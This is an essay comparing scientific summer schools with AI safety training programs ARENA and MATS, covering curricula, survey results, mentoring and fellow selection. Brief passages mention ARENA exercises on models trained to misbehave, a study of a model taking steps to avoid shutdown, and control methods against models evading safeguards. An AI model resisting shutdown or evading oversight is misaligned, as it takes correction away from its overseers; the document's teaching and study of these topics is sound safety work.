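Synthetic biologists redesign genes and cells to perform new functions. Four of them started a course at Cold Spring Harbor in 2013 and had to decide what to teach in a field that was changing quickly. *Ten Years of the Synthetic Biology Summer Course at Cold Spring Harbor* (Haynes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the course with the laboratory's yeast genetics course, which could rely on well-established techniques and concepts. Synthetic biology had no such foundations, so the founders taught everyone a few techniques in the first week and let students choose research projects in the second.

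The course takes sixteen students, in three sections. During the first week, each section does four one-day practicals. In the first year these covered running genes in a test tube without living cells, assembling DNA, modeling networks of genes on a computer, and controlling genes in bacteria. Instructors can replace a topic without redesigning the rest, and in 2014 they added the gene-editing technology CRISPR. In the second week, instructors offer projects from their own laboratories. Students join one for three days, then form new groups and join another.

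The founders took this "learn-by-doing" approach from a physiology course at Woods Hole in Massachusetts, which had long taught many methods rather than one. Spudich (2024), in *One must reconstitute the functions of interest from purified proteins*, recalls spending the summers of 1962 and 1963 there. Instructors taught bacterial genetics, the physical chemistry of proteins and new kinds of microscopy, and one of them introduced him to muscle research. He then spent decades studying the proteins that move muscles, and he credits the course with teaching him to combine approaches. This is one successful scientist's recollection, but it is plausible that other students in a varied bench course may also find a problem to work on, even if they share no experiment with their classmates.

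The synthetic biology instructors gave students a common task without prescribing a method. In the Five Primer Challenge, everyone starts with the same loop of DNA, which makes bacteria glow a moderate green. Students have three or four days to make the bacteria glow as brightly as possible, using up to five short pieces of DNA that they design themselves. They try very different strategies, but they can tell whose worked best because the starting point and the measurement are the same.

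The course had 143 students between 2013 and 2023. Of these, 43 went on to jobs in industrial biotechnology, 16 to faculty positions and 17 to postdoctoral fellowships. Haynes and colleagues suggest in their review that the course makes people more competitive, but 58% of the students were working on doctorates when they attended, and most people who finish a doctorate take a new job. The instructors also prefer applicants whose careers are well underway. Haynes and colleagues have taught the course, so they are not neutral judges of it.

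The publications are more informative because they can be traced to particular experiments. In 2013 students and instructors used the cell-free system to measure, for the first time, how fast networks made only of RNA respond, and published the result. Work on cell-free sensors in the 2015 course led one of the students to develop a new diagnostic technology. Two of the instructors, Vincent Noireaux and Chase Beisel, combined CRISPR with the cell-free system for the course, which nobody had reported doing before. This work became their first joint publication. Teaching together gave established researchers a reason to collaborate, and a program that tracked only its students could easily overlook such collaborations.

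Every student receives that year's manual of experiments and protocols. Haynes and colleagues say it will be important to develop a manual for wider use, like the one that instructors of the bacterial genetics course published in 2023. According to Johnston's *Celebrating 60 Years of the Cold Spring Harbor Phage Course*, that course descends from the phage course, which its organizers rebuilt in the 1970s after cloning changed the field.

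### Les Houches, a school without a laboratory

Cécile Morette, a French theoretical physicist, opened a summer school at Les Houches in 1951. She wrote in *Les Houches Summer School* (Europhysics News, 1969) that French graduates had been struggling to get started in research because only experts could understand the papers and newcomers had no contacts in the laboratories that interested them.

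More than 200 people applied for the first session, and about 25, from eleven countries, spent eight weeks there. They heard lectures in the mornings, mainly on quantum mechanics, quantum field theory and nuclear physics, and usually had study groups or seminars in the afternoons. The lectures were optional, but attendance was high. Twelve physicists taught that summer, each for part of the session.

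Students at Les Houches lived in chalets and converted granaries on the mountainside and discussed physics over meals with the people who had developed it. Wolfgang Pauli, a pioneer of quantum mechanics, came every year and helped plan the program to make sure that the school would tackle "the real problems" and not "float in a vacuum." Students at Les Houches depended more on somebody like Pauli to point out their misunderstandings than students in a laboratory, who can discover them when an experiment fails. When Enrico Fermi came in 1954, he was beginning to feel ill but gave all his time to students who wanted to continue the discussions from his lectures.

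These stories come from the founder. Verschueren (2019), in *Cécile Morette and the Les Houches summer school for theoretical physics*, warns that she consciously built a mythology around the school, although he too concludes that it became an international model. Université Grenoble Alpes' *Les Houches School of Physics* mentions former students who won the Nobel Prize in Physics or the Fields Medal. But the school turned away seven of every eight applicants, so some of its students would probably have had distinguished careers whatever it taught.

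Accounts by later visitors suggest that the arrangements encouraged conversation. Europhysics News (1999) describes a lecture theater kept small so that everyone could participate. *A physicist's summer sanctuary* (Renaux-Petel, Schillo and Trevisan, 2014) describes a four-week cosmology session that the three had attended as students the year before. Lecturers stayed as long as their schedules allowed. There were no formal assignments, though some lecturers suggested exercises, and long midday breaks left time for discussion. The three thought students learned at least as much from impromptu discussions with one another as from the lectures.

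Morette revised her program for much the same reason that Hopkins later wanted to replace the tumor virus course. For the first few years the school taught the basics of quantum and statistical mechanics. By 1958 a good number of European universities were teaching these well, so the school began choosing a different theme each year, such as low-temperature physics in 1961 and physical problems in biology in 1969. Experienced physicists could use the school to enter a new branch of their subject, and some who had taught at Les Houches came back as students.

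### Telluride, shared robots and separate projects

Neuromorphic engineers build chips and robots modeled on nervous systems, such as electronic retinas. In 1993 a group of them held a two-day meeting in a mountain condominium in California. The workshop moved to Telluride, Colorado, the next year and has been held there ever since, according to the Telluride workshop's *History of Workshop*.

*Workshops on Neuromorphic Engineering* (Sejnowski, Koch and Douglas, 1997), the organizers' report on the 1997 workshop, describes how 52 people from fields including physics, robotics and neurophysiology spent three weeks in a renovated school. They heard two lectures each morning, because three had left too little time for questions. Introductory tutorials taught chip design and ways for chips to communicate. Participants spent the rest of the day, and often much of the night, in discussion groups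 or on projects. The organizers drove a van full of computers from California and had robots flown in from Zurich.

Participants chose projects that had little in common, such as connecting an artificial retina to a robot, or modeling how lampreys swim or how locusts avoid collisions. But many used the same small mobile robot, called Koala. The organizers had brought four, and participants ran both a vision system and a hearing system on one of them. Many of the laboratories planned to buy their own. Sejnowski and colleagues expected this to bring "a modest degree of standardization" to the field.

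The description "modest" was about right. Sharing a type of robot makes it easier to borrow a colleague's program or combine two systems, but a group whose robot follows lines and a group whose robot turns toward sounds still have no common score. Some projects at the workshop came closer to a standard setup by comparing several learning algorithms on the same kind of robot.

Commercial suppliers also influenced which hardware people shared. A Swiss company made and sold the Koala. In 2015 four IBM researchers brought their company's new TrueNorth chip solely to get participants to use it in their own projects (Alvarez-Icaza, Arthur and colleagues, 2015, *Telluride Neuromorphic Cognition Engineering Workshop*). A company can supply both equipment and experts, which is a great help to a small field. But it can also discontinue the product, whereas any competent laboratory could keep growing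 T4.

Mostly, the work itself holds the workshop together. In the 2026 format advertised by Johns Hopkins University, participants contribute to several projects, in groups that meet in the afternoon and again after dinner. They live in shared condominiums, and the Telluride workshop's *About Workshop* calls their annual appearance in the town's Fourth of July parade a highlight. The auditory group's one rule for the 2025 workshop was that every project must include people from at least two institutions. Slaney's *Call for Telluride Neuromorphic Cognition Engineering Workshop* describes the aim as pilot experiments that people can take home and complete. The two-institution rule means they also go home with a collaborator elsewhere who has a reason to stay in touch.

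Sejnowski and colleagues reported in 1997 that a number of long-term collaborations had already emerged. They were writing to the National Science Foundation, which had provided the first grant, so they had an incentive to be positive. Still, the growth they described, from a handful of universities to many institutions in the United States and Europe, suggests that participants continued the work after returning home.

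### What residence and lectures can replace

The table applies the tests used for the phage course. "Probably" means that established researchers taught on site, but it is unclear how many stayed for most of the course.

| Feature | Cloning, 1980–81 | Synthetic biology, 2013–23 | Les Houches, 1951 | Telluride, 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared core method | Present | Present | Partial | Partial |
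| Standard research setup | Partial | Partial | Absent | Partial |
| Hands-on practice | Present | Present | Partial | Present |
| Senior mentors in residence | Probably present | Probably present | Partial | Probably present |
| Bonds within the cohort | Partial | Present | Partial | Present |

Les Houches is famous for its residents, but it gets only "partial" for mentors because the lecturers came for parts of an eight-week session. Its rating for bonds reflects how little is recorded about what the first students did together afterward.

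Hands-on practice does not require a common method. Participants at Telluride chose what to build, and Delbrück's 1968 students switched between working on a moth and a mussel.

None of the four courses had a complete standard research setup, so organizers can run a productive course without one, at least if researchers can compare results some other way, as gene cloners could. Telluride's participants had less to compare, and their organizers welcomed even a common robot.

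The effect of residence is harder to judge because students at all four courses lived or worked alongside at least some of their teachers. We therefore cannot tell from these cases how well the courses would have worked if teachers had advised students remotely.

Les Houches is weaker evidence than it first appears that a field can rely on residence and lectures alone. The school had no laboratory, but Morette did not need to provide a standard setup because experimenters elsewhere had already produced measurements that theorists accepted. Students still had such measurements in 2013, when those studying cosmology heard the results of the Planck mission, a satellite that had mapped the oldest light in the universe. They could go home to different countries and test different theories against the same map. In a field without such measurements, the same eight weeks might produce friendships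 and lively arguments but no way to settle them. Theory programs in alignment can partly avoid this problem because mathematicians can check a proof without a laboratory, though they cannot tell from the proof alone whether its assumptions hold for a real system.

Lectures also do little to pass on technique. Van Ommen could write down what he had learned at the bench, and colleagues who had never left the Netherlands could try it. A physicist who missed Les Houches could read the lectures, but only people who could talk to Pauli could learn his sense of which problems were real.

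## ARENA, a taught course with shared exercises

ARENA is the closest thing in alignment to a bench course. Its exercises are free for anyone to download. The eighth run, ARENA 8.0, ran in London from May 25 to June 26, 2026. According to ARENA's report, 571 people applied, 27 started and 26 finished. Twelve of the 26 had doctorates or were working toward them, and the cohort's expertise ranged from epidemiology to particle physics. Eight had already done some work or research in AI safety.

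### Five weeks in London

The first week was an optional review of neural networks, and only two people skipped it. Participants practiced with PyTorch, a software library for building networks, and studied backpropagation, the method for calculating how each weight should change during training.

In the second week everyone built a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, and then studied how it works inside. ARENA has more exercises for this week than anyone can finish. *How to work through the ARENA program on your own*, by a participant in an earlier run, counts nine days of material. People therefore do the first exercises together and then choose from the rest. Even so, some participants in 2026 got only about halfway through what ARENA had intended them to cover.

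The third week covered reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Participants programmed agents for simple simulated tasks, then applied the same methods to a language model, as developers do when they train on human judgments. In 2025, at least, the exercises dealt mainly with adjusting the model to a given reward, and only the bonus material covered learning the reward from people's preferences. ARENA therefore taught little about the human judges whose errors can make a model sycophantic.

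In the fourth week, participants designed evaluations. They chose which danger to test for, used a language model to generate questions, and ran the tests with Inspect, UK AISI's software library for evaluations. They also built AI agents and tried some AI control methods, which are safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to get around them.

Participants spent the last week on their own research project. ARENA encourages them to replicate a paper but also accepts other well-defined projects. That week they also heard career talks and could speak one-to-one with alumni working in AI safety.

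Callum McDougall, ARENA's founder, wrote several new sets of exercises for 2026, which he describes in *New ARENA material*. In one, participants examine small models that researchers trained to misbehave. Another revisits an experiment in which a model took steps to avoid being shut down before it had finished its tasks. Participants test whether the model was misaligned or whether there is a more ordinary explanation, such as confusion.

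### Finding a circuit in a small model

In one interpretability exercise, participants work through a published study of GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to," the model usually continues with "Mary." Participants look for the parts of the network that produce this answer. *Week 8*, from a Northeastern University course that teaches the same case, calls such a set of parts a circuit and defines it as "a minimal, faithful subgraph" that implements a specific behavior. This means that the set has no unnecessary parts and behaves like the whole model on this task.

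Most parts of this circuit are attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. GPT-2 small has 144 of them in 12 layers. The model finally gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. In one example, "Mary" had a probability of 68.3% and "John" had 2.3%.

Participants subtract the logit for "John" from the logit for "Mary." The difference equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, here ln(68.3 ÷ 2.3), or about 3.4. A positive number means that the model gives the right name a higher probability, and zero means that it gives both names the same probability. Other plausible words, such as "them," do not affect the measure.

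The participant then runs a second sentence in which Mary gives the drink, so that "John" is the right answer. Suppose the difference is now −3.4 (the negative figures here are invented). The participant reruns the second sentence, replacing one head's output with the output it produced for the first sentence. If the difference rises to −1.4, the substitution has recovered 2.0 of the 6.8 points between the two sentences, or about 29%. The participant repeats this for all 144 heads and plots the results on a grid, where the few heads that matter stand out.

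A finer technique, path patching, alters only the signal one head sends to another, which shows how the heads work together. The original researchers found a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others pass this information on, and a final group copies the name that occurs only once.

Automated tests check the output of each function participants write, and ARENA provides solutions to every exercise. Participants can also switch off the heads outside the circuit to see whether the model still prefers "Mary." The results are easier to reproduce than a plaque count, because two people who run the same sentences through identical copies of the model should get the same numbers, apart from rounding.

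But somebody has already found this circuit, whereas Delbrück's students ended their course by working on an open question. ARENA's participants usually don't do that until the project week, when they might look for the circuit behind a different behavior.

### Pairs, assistants and visitors

A typical day starts with a lecture at ten and ends at six, with about six hours of work. Participants work in pairs and take turns at the keyboard. *How to work through the ARENA program on your own* explains that taking turns gives each person some relief, which makes long days of concentrated work feasible, and that one partner often knows what to do when the other is stuck. A common syllabus makes it easier to pair people up and lets the teaching assistants prepare for their questions.

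ARENA participants spend about two minutes on a feedback form at the end of each day. Their answers about pair programming go into an algorithm that tries to match people who work well together. This is more care than the phage course took over pairing. TARA instead gave everyone a new partner each week to help them meet more people. Some of its participants did not engage fully with their partners, or felt that a gap in skill held them back.

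An algorithm may prevent such mismatches, but people could then get to know fewer members of their cohort. No one seems to have compared the two arrangements. Many participants in ARENA 8.0 thought pair programming was the most valuable part of the format, but opinions varied more about it than about anything else in the program.

Four teaching assistants helped during the run, and participants could call one over through the office chat. One participant wrote that Nicky Pochinkov "always starts running" to answer a question. About ten people criticized the morning lectures, mostly for feeling rushed, but a similar number praised them.

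At least two guest speakers came each week, from organizations including Google DeepMind, Meta, UK AISI and Apollo Research. One of them, Liza Tennant of Google DeepMind, had taken the course. A participant in ARENA 6.0, Alex Modell of Imperial College, gave a talk to his cohort, according to ARENA's report on that run.

### Lunch at LISA and a long commute

ARENA takes place at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office in Shoreditch. ARENA told applicants that Apollo Research, the staff of several fellowships and many independent researchers work there. Participants rated the value of being at LISA 9.4 out of 10 on average, and 21 of the 26 gave it a 10. Many said they learned most about the wider field at the shared lunches and dinners. One wrote that eating with different people "decreases the threshold for getting help or opinions from others."

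LISA has also become crowded, as Watson feared Cold Spring Harbor would. Four participants said the crowding affected their concentration, and some mentioned talks held next to the main working area.

Participants stayed in Canary Wharf, 40 minutes from LISA door to door, in rooms without air conditioning during a series of heat waves. Several thought a closer building would have strengthened bonds within the cohort, because people could have traveled together and shared more of their free time. ARENA had housed the previous cohort in a single building near the office. According to ARENA's report on that run, participants praised the chance to get to know one another there.

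The ratings are consistent with this explanation. Overall enjoyment was 9.7 out of 10 in the run with nearby shared housing, compared with 8.8 in ARENA 8.0 and 8.9 in ARENA 6.0, when participants stayed in separate rented apartments up to about half an hour away. But the cohorts differed in other ways too, and heat and crowding may explain part of the drop. Asked about the most valuable thing they had gained, 12 of 26 participants in ARENA 8.0 mentioned personal connections in the field, compared with 12 of 29 in the run before. The commute may have left them fewer evenings with their cohort, but it does not seem to have stopped them from meeting people.

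### What the surveys measured

ARENA surveyed all 26 participants before the first day and again on the last day, asking them each time to rate their own skills from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). The reports on the two previous runs used the same design.

| | ARENA 6.0, Sept.–Oct. 2025 | ARENA 7.0, Jan.–Feb. 2026 | ARENA 8.0, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants surveyed | 27 | 29 | 26 |
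| Interpretability, before and after | 3.7 → 6.1 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2 → 5.8 | 4.0 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 6.0 |
| Evaluations | 4.2 → 7.0 | 4.5 → 7.9 | 3.7 → 7.3 |
| Estimated weeks to learn the material alone | 10.8 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| Value of being at LISA | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Confirmed full-time AI safety jobs | 4 | None reported | 6 |

Participants reported larger gains when the survey asked about a specific task. In ARENA 8.0, average confidence in finding a circuit rose from 4.3 to 7.9. Confidence in building a simple transformer rose from 6.6 to 9.2, and 16 people gave themselves a 10.

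These ratings measure confidence rather than skill, and participants may judge themselves by a different standard as they learn. Some ARENA 6.0 participants said they hadn't realized at the start how much they didn't know, so their first ratings were probably too high and the true gain was larger. But people who have just enjoyed a five-week course paid for by the organizers may give generous ratings on the last day. ARENA could test skill directly by giving participants an unfamiliar exercise before and after the course and recording how many solve it without help. This would take little extra work because ARENA's exercises already come with automated tests.

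The 9.6 weeks is the sum of participants' estimates for the four taught weeks: 2.6 for the basics, 2.4 for interpretability, 3.3 for reinforcement learning and 1.3 for evaluations. It should therefore be compared with those four weeks, not with the full five-week course. By these estimates, participants saved a lot of time on reinforcement learning and very little on evaluations.

The estimates also assume that people would have finished the material alone. TARA asked its participants how likely they would have been to do so, and the average answer was 41.8%. One participant in ARENA 8.0 wrote that the main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen" rather than speed.

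The job figures provide little evidence of the course's effect. All six people with confirmed jobs had received their offers before ARENA 8.0 began. Six others were still applying for jobs, and two of them said this was a direct result of being at ARENA or LISA. These two cases are the best evidence in the report that the course affected anyone's employment.

ARENA also had no comparison group, and it accepted only 5% or 6% of applicants, so many of its participants might have done well without the course. The acceptance rate is uncertain because ARENA says in one place that it made 30 offers and in another that it selected 35 people, eight of whom could not attend. The second account matches the 27 people who started, while the first matches only if three people declined.

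In the comments on *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, James Hindmarch, who leads the program, wrote that ARENA had tried to address this by looking at applicants near the admission cutoff, and had found that attending did have an effect. This comparison is sensible because people just above and just below a cutoff should be fairly similar. But ARENA has not published the analysis, and Hindmarch acknowledged that the effect could come from the prestige of having attended.

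### The exercises as a manual

Like the cloning manual, ARENA's exercises can reach people who never attend the course. They are notebooks, documents that combine explanations with code the reader can run and complete.

*How ARENA course material gets made* describes how the author turned the circuit study and two other topics into exercises. For each, he reproduced the core results over one intense weekend, writing explanations to himself whenever he did not understand something. He then worked out what he had needed to know for each piece of code and wrote exercises that covered one idea at a time. He prefers subjects that researchers are actively working on, and he left out one influential interpretability technique partly because few people were still developing it.

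Another organizer used ARENA's curriculum to run TARA, which taught 21 people in Sydney and Melbourne on 14 Saturdays in 2025. An assistant helped remotely, and 19 participants completed the program. The full curriculum would have taken 25 weeks at that pace, so TARA dropped reinforcement learning. It spent about 900 Australian dollars per participant, but it had free rooms and relied on volunteers for much of the work.

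The Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI), a student group, runs a shorter version called ARBOx. Its *Apply for ARBOx* (2024) advertised the first run as a two-week "condensed variant of the ARENA syllabus," and its *Apply for ARBOx4* (2026) announced the fourth for the summer of 2026. The second run devoted a day to the circuit exercise. Of 19 participants who answered a survey about that run, 14 were happy with its length and the other five wanted more time.

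Other organizers have wanted to use ARENA's material since at least 2023. Kathryn O'Rourke and McDougall reported that year that ML4Good, another training program, had asked to use parts of it, and that ARENA's online group for people studying it had more than 300 members. After ARENA 6.0, ARENA's organizers decided they could do more good by helping outside programs and independent learners than by making small improvements in London.

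At least two other courses use the exercises as their main text, so a newcomer in Sydney or Oxford can follow much the same instructions as one in London. It is unclear how many people finish the exercises outside a course. The cloning manual's sales and citations were much better evidence that it was widely used.

ARENA can revise its exercises faster than a publisher can revise a printed manual, and McDougall tests the notebooks so that learners do not lose hours to outdated software. TARA's organizers still provided lectures, partners and an assistant, and participants doubted that they would have finished alone. The organizers also took a deposit of 150 Australian dollars from each participant and returned 165 to those who finished.

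### What the exercises leave out

The participant who wrote the 2025 guide to independent study was surprised that ARENA's curriculum had "almost no content on how to align AI systems," apart from part of the procedure for training on human feedback. It had nothing on AI control or scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot easily check themselves). ARENA has since added material on control, but participants in ARENA 8.0 still asked for scalable oversight and for practice working with AI agents that write code.

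Some also wanted to know what distinguishes a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to choose a baseline and judge statistical significance. This is a notable gap, because people need to know how to interpret an evaluation's results as well as how to build one. The syllabus has no exercises in proving theorems or designing incentives, so it offers little to people such as the economists and complexity theorists whom UK AISI is trying to recruit.

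*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* objects more broadly that the exercises are small and self-contained, with a right answer and ready-made tests, while researchers have to decide what to test and work without knowing whether they are right. Its author, who took the course, later worked there as a teaching assistant and is now a research manager at MATS, suggests replacing most of the exercises with four research projects of a week each and requiring entrants to be familiar with the current material. Another former participant agreed that solving set problems had not done much for their research, and said they had gained more from the people they met and from the confidence to try.

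Hindmarch replied that such projects would probably be more effective for people who already knew the material, but that few applicants could learn it on their own. TARA's survey supports him on that point. He also noted that many other programs already concentrate on research. The two sides disagree partly about who attends ARENA. The exercises seem a reasonable place to start for an epidemiologist who has never trained a network. The eight participants with experience in AI safety might have gained more from extra project time, and several people in ARENA 8.0 asked for a longer project. The phage course partly solved this problem by letting students stay on for their own projects.

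AI models that write code have weakened the case for some of the exercises. McDougall used to advise participants to work without such help, but now suggests that more of them use it to move faster and complete only the exercises that seem worthwhile. Researchers still have to notice when AI-written code runs but gives a misleading result, and some of his new exercises train this kind of judgment. In one, participants must explain why an experiment failed.

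### ARENA on the five features

ARENA has a shared core method. Every participant builds a transformer, examines its internals, trains a model using rewards and writes an evaluation. Researchers elsewhere use these techniques routinely. The circuit exercise, for example, also appears in Northeastern's course and in a tutorial for TransformerLens, an interpretability library that ARENA teaches. Participants also get hands-on practice, spending far more time writing code than listening to lectures.

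ARENA only partly standardizes its research setup. Everyone studies the same model with the same measure during an exercise, but each project in the final week has its own model and measure. The syllabus does not show whether outside groups use the same models and measures in their research.

ARENA also only partly provides senior mentors in residence. Established researchers work at LISA all day and participants can talk to them at lunch, but the researchers are there to do their own jobs. Guest speakers stay only for their talks. The teaching assistants are on site, and some, including McDougall, do research themselves, but they rotate, and ARENA brings them in mainly to help with exercises.

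There is only partial evidence so far that ARENA cohorts form lasting bonds. The participants of ARENA 8.0 worked side by side for a month or more, but they went home only in June 2026, and there is no evidence yet of how many have stayed in touch or worked together since. Earlier runs offer some encouraging signs, as several 2023 participants continued their projects long after the course ended, and former participants such as Tennant return to speak to new ones.

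## MATS, a mentored research fellowship

MATS fellows join different streams and start on separate projects soon after they arrive, whereas ARENA's participants follow one syllabus. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes the largest cohort so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The mentors came from groups such as Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley.

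### From application to extension

Applying to MATS is more like finding a PhD supervisor than enrolling in a course. Applicants first choose from seven broad tracks, including empirical research, theory and biosecurity. Those who pass a central review then apply to individual streams. Mentors rank the applicants they want, applicants rank the streams, and MATS uses both rankings to decide on offers.

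Most fellows spend the main program in Berkeley, and most of the others work in London. MATS's first autumn cohort ran for ten weeks and finished on December 4, 2026. For the twelve-week cohort that starts in January, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month and up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical tracks, and covers housing, meals and travel.

How a project begins depends on the stream. In the "megastream," which pools many mentors, dozens of researchers pitch projects at an opening session. Fellows try some of the projects for about a week before stating their preferences. One cybersecurity stream assigns fellows a direction and lets them decide how to pursue it. In a stream on the theory of agents, the mentor and the fellow talk until they settle on a topic, ideally by the second week. Halfway through the program, fellows usually submit a research plan, and at the end they present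 their results at a symposium.

More than 80% of fellows then receive a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, according to MATS. In an earlier post, MATS estimated that extensions make up about 60% of all the time fellows spend in the program. Fellows are supposed to turn their projects into publications during the extension. MATS found that 75% of the 36 fellows in the spring 2024 extension published results in some form. Phage students who stayed at Cold Spring Harbor after the course had only the rest of the summer.

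### How MATS grew and dropped its common course

MATS had 63 fellows and 20 mentors in winter 2023–24, according to its *Winter 2024*, and reports having about 90 fellows and 40 mentors the next summer. That is a drop from about three fellows per mentor to just over two. Fellows don't necessarily get more attention, though, because several mentors may share a project.

Earlier cohorts had prepared for their research with a common course, Alignment 201. MATS's *Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* explains that the program dropped it because of time constraints and feedback from fellows. Its designers had also made it for remote students with varied backgrounds and little help from facilitators, limits that MATS did not have.

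MATS replaced the course with seven weekly discussions during the fellowship, on questions such as how hard alignment is and what AI companies are doing. These introduced fellows to arguments and to one another but did not teach a research technique. The median fellow attended four of the seven. About 57% would have preferred fewer discussions, so MATS planned to make them opt-in.

This is only weak evidence against common training, because fellows with a project to present in March had more urgent work, whereas students on a bench course have no other project.

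### Mentors by the hour

MATS tells fellows to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus messages. In winter 2023–24, fellows reported that mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with them and a mean of three, so some fellows must have gotten far more time than others.

Two hours of mentoring a week for ten weeks is 20 hours. The 1945 phage course had 18 half-day sessions over three weeks. If each session lasted four hours, each student spent 72 hours with Delbrück or his assistants, but shared them with five others.

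MATS fellows also see their mentors mainly by appointment. Between weekly meetings, fellows can send messages, and mentors who state a response time typically promise an answer within a day or two. In one remote mentorship in winter 2023–24, the weekly meeting shrank to 20 or 30 minutes toward the end, and the fellow reported working "mostly alone with the help of others." Another fellow's mentor knew the project only in outline, but the fellow got enough guidance from a colleague in the cohort and a research manager. Fellows rated their mentors 8.1 out of 10 on average, so these cases were probably not typical.

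ARC comes closest to having mentors in residence. Its fellows work in ARC's offices and see their mentor for at least an hour a week, often two or three. They typically spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work. MATS does not seem to publish how many of its other mentors work in the same building as their fellows. Some fellows choose London to be near a mentor, and some mentors accept remote fellows.

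Bringing every mentor on site would interfere with the mentors' own research. In winter 2023–24, 95% of mentors said that spending time on one more fellow would have left them less time for their own projects. Delbrück could continue his research at Cold Spring Harbor because he could work on phages there, but a company researcher who studies unreleased models probably cannot take them to MATS's offices. ARC avoids this problem by bringing the fellow to the mentor, but an AI company that did the same would have to let outsiders into its building.

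### What research managers add

MATS used to offer fellows optional coaching on matters such as planning and productivity. The coaches usually did not meet the mentors, and two fellows with the same mentor might have different coaches, so nobody could easily spot a problem that both fellows shared.

In autumn 2023 MATS tried having a staff member meet weekly with each fellow mentored by Ethan Perez. The staff member asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, whether the fellow needed more computing power and whether they had feedback for Perez, then summarized the answers for him. Perez said these notes provided "almost all of the value" of his one-to-one check-ins. MATS adopted the system that winter, and research managers now meet most fellows and mentors weekly.

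Of the fellows who answered the final survey that winter, 92% had met a research manager at least once. The median fellow estimated a gain of ten productive hours over the program and valued the service at $1,000. The median mentor estimated a gain of four hours and valued it at $3,000. These are guesses by people who did not pay for the service, but they suggest that it helped with more than paperwork. One fellow realized while talking to a manager that lack of sleep was a main cause of their slow progress.

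Many of the managers have changed fields themselves. The staff list on MATS's website includes a plasma physicist, a marine scientist and a former data analyst for a baseball team. They can help a newcomer through a difficult month, and some have the background to give technical advice. But they don't direct the science, so they can only partly replace a resident mentor.

### Neel Nanda's five weeks

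Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and his stream has come closest to teaching a common method before projects start. For winter 2023–24 he admitted 30 people to an online training phase. During the first three weeks, he did research in front of them and lectured on core techniques. They read papers together, including the study of the circuit that ARENA's participants reconstruct, and did a lot of pair programming. They then spent two weeks on a research sprint in pairs. Nanda chose ten of them for the fellowship, mainly by how they had done in the sprint.

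The training has since become less uniform. Nanda writes in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open* that about 32 people were to enter the five-week phase for winter 2026 and should expect "unstructured, self-driven learning." The first three weeks were part-time, and participants could spend them however they liked. The sprint remained, and about eight people were to continue to the fellowship. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) announced another five-week phase for February and March 2026.

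Nanda doesn't insist on a particular technique, but he warns against using a complicated one when a simpler one would work. He sees his main job as lending fellows his "research taste," which includes choosing a good problem, designing a clean experiment and knowing when to give up. He argues that this judgment is slow to acquire but quick to use. If he is right, the hour and a half a week he spends with each pair may be enough, and a mentor may not need to live on site. But the fellows must be able to do the daily coding and experiments without him.

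The training phase also benefited people who did not advance. In the summer 2025 round, five of them found other mentors at MATS, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. He admits that some participants find the competition very stressful.

### The summer 2026 selection formula

*MATS fellow selection* (2026), a website with no named author, gives the most detailed account of how MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows. Whoever made the site, in May 2026, had access to internal applications, mentor evaluations and survey answers, and wanted to improve selection for the autumn. MATS does not seem to have endorsed the site publicly, so its recommendations are not necessarily MATS policy.

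Some of the site's figures are consistent with MATS's own. According to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied and 126 (5.7%) received offers. MATS gives the size of the cohort as 120 and tells applicants that the usual acceptance rate is 4% to 7%. But the site's summaries sometimes contradict its tables. According to the summary in *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?*, streams almost never ranked the lowest-scoring applicants they reviewed, but in the table they ranked 19% of the lowest tenth. The tables are probably more reliable, though errors in the data would affect both.

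Summer 2026 was the first time MATS reviewed applications centrally. In the empirical track, by far the largest, an AI model graded applicants, and a formula combined the grades:

score = 0.50 × relevance × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Relevance was 1.0 if the applicant's experience directly matched the streams they had applied to, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant. Suppose three applicants each have 8 for research skills, 7 for technical execution and 7 for soft skills:

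| Experience | Research part | Other parts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 4.0 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| Adjacent | 3.4 | 3.5 | 6.9 |
| Distant | 2.4 | 3.5 | 5.9 |

These grades only illustrate the arithmetic. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that applicants who reached the streams scored about 2.5 on average. On a ten-point scale, the distant applicant would score only 7.4 even with 10s for both other grades, less than the direct applicant's 7.5.

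The technical execution score put some newcomers at a further disadvantage. It was 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics, so mathematics made up only 7% of the overall score, compared with 17.5% for machine-learning engineering. Delbrück's admission test was almost the reverse, since it covered mathematics and required no biology.

Some discount is reasonable, because an excellent ecologist who has never trained a neural network might need much of the ten or twelve weeks to learn how. MATS also used the formula only to decide who reached the streams, and it made exceptions. It advanced 14 people with low scores because they had done very well on a coding test, and well over 100 because an AI model had recommended them for particular streams.

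The evidence for the discount is weaker than it looks. *Are the composite weights right?* found that other multipliers would hardly have improved the predictions. But it predicted only whether a stream ranked an applicant, and it covered only people who had already reached the streams. If mentors prefer applicants with familiar backgrounds, a formula that penalizes unfamiliar ones will predict their choices well, whether or not those choices are good. When the analysis was written, mentors had not yet rated any of the summer 2026 fellows, so nobody could check the formula against the fellows' performance.

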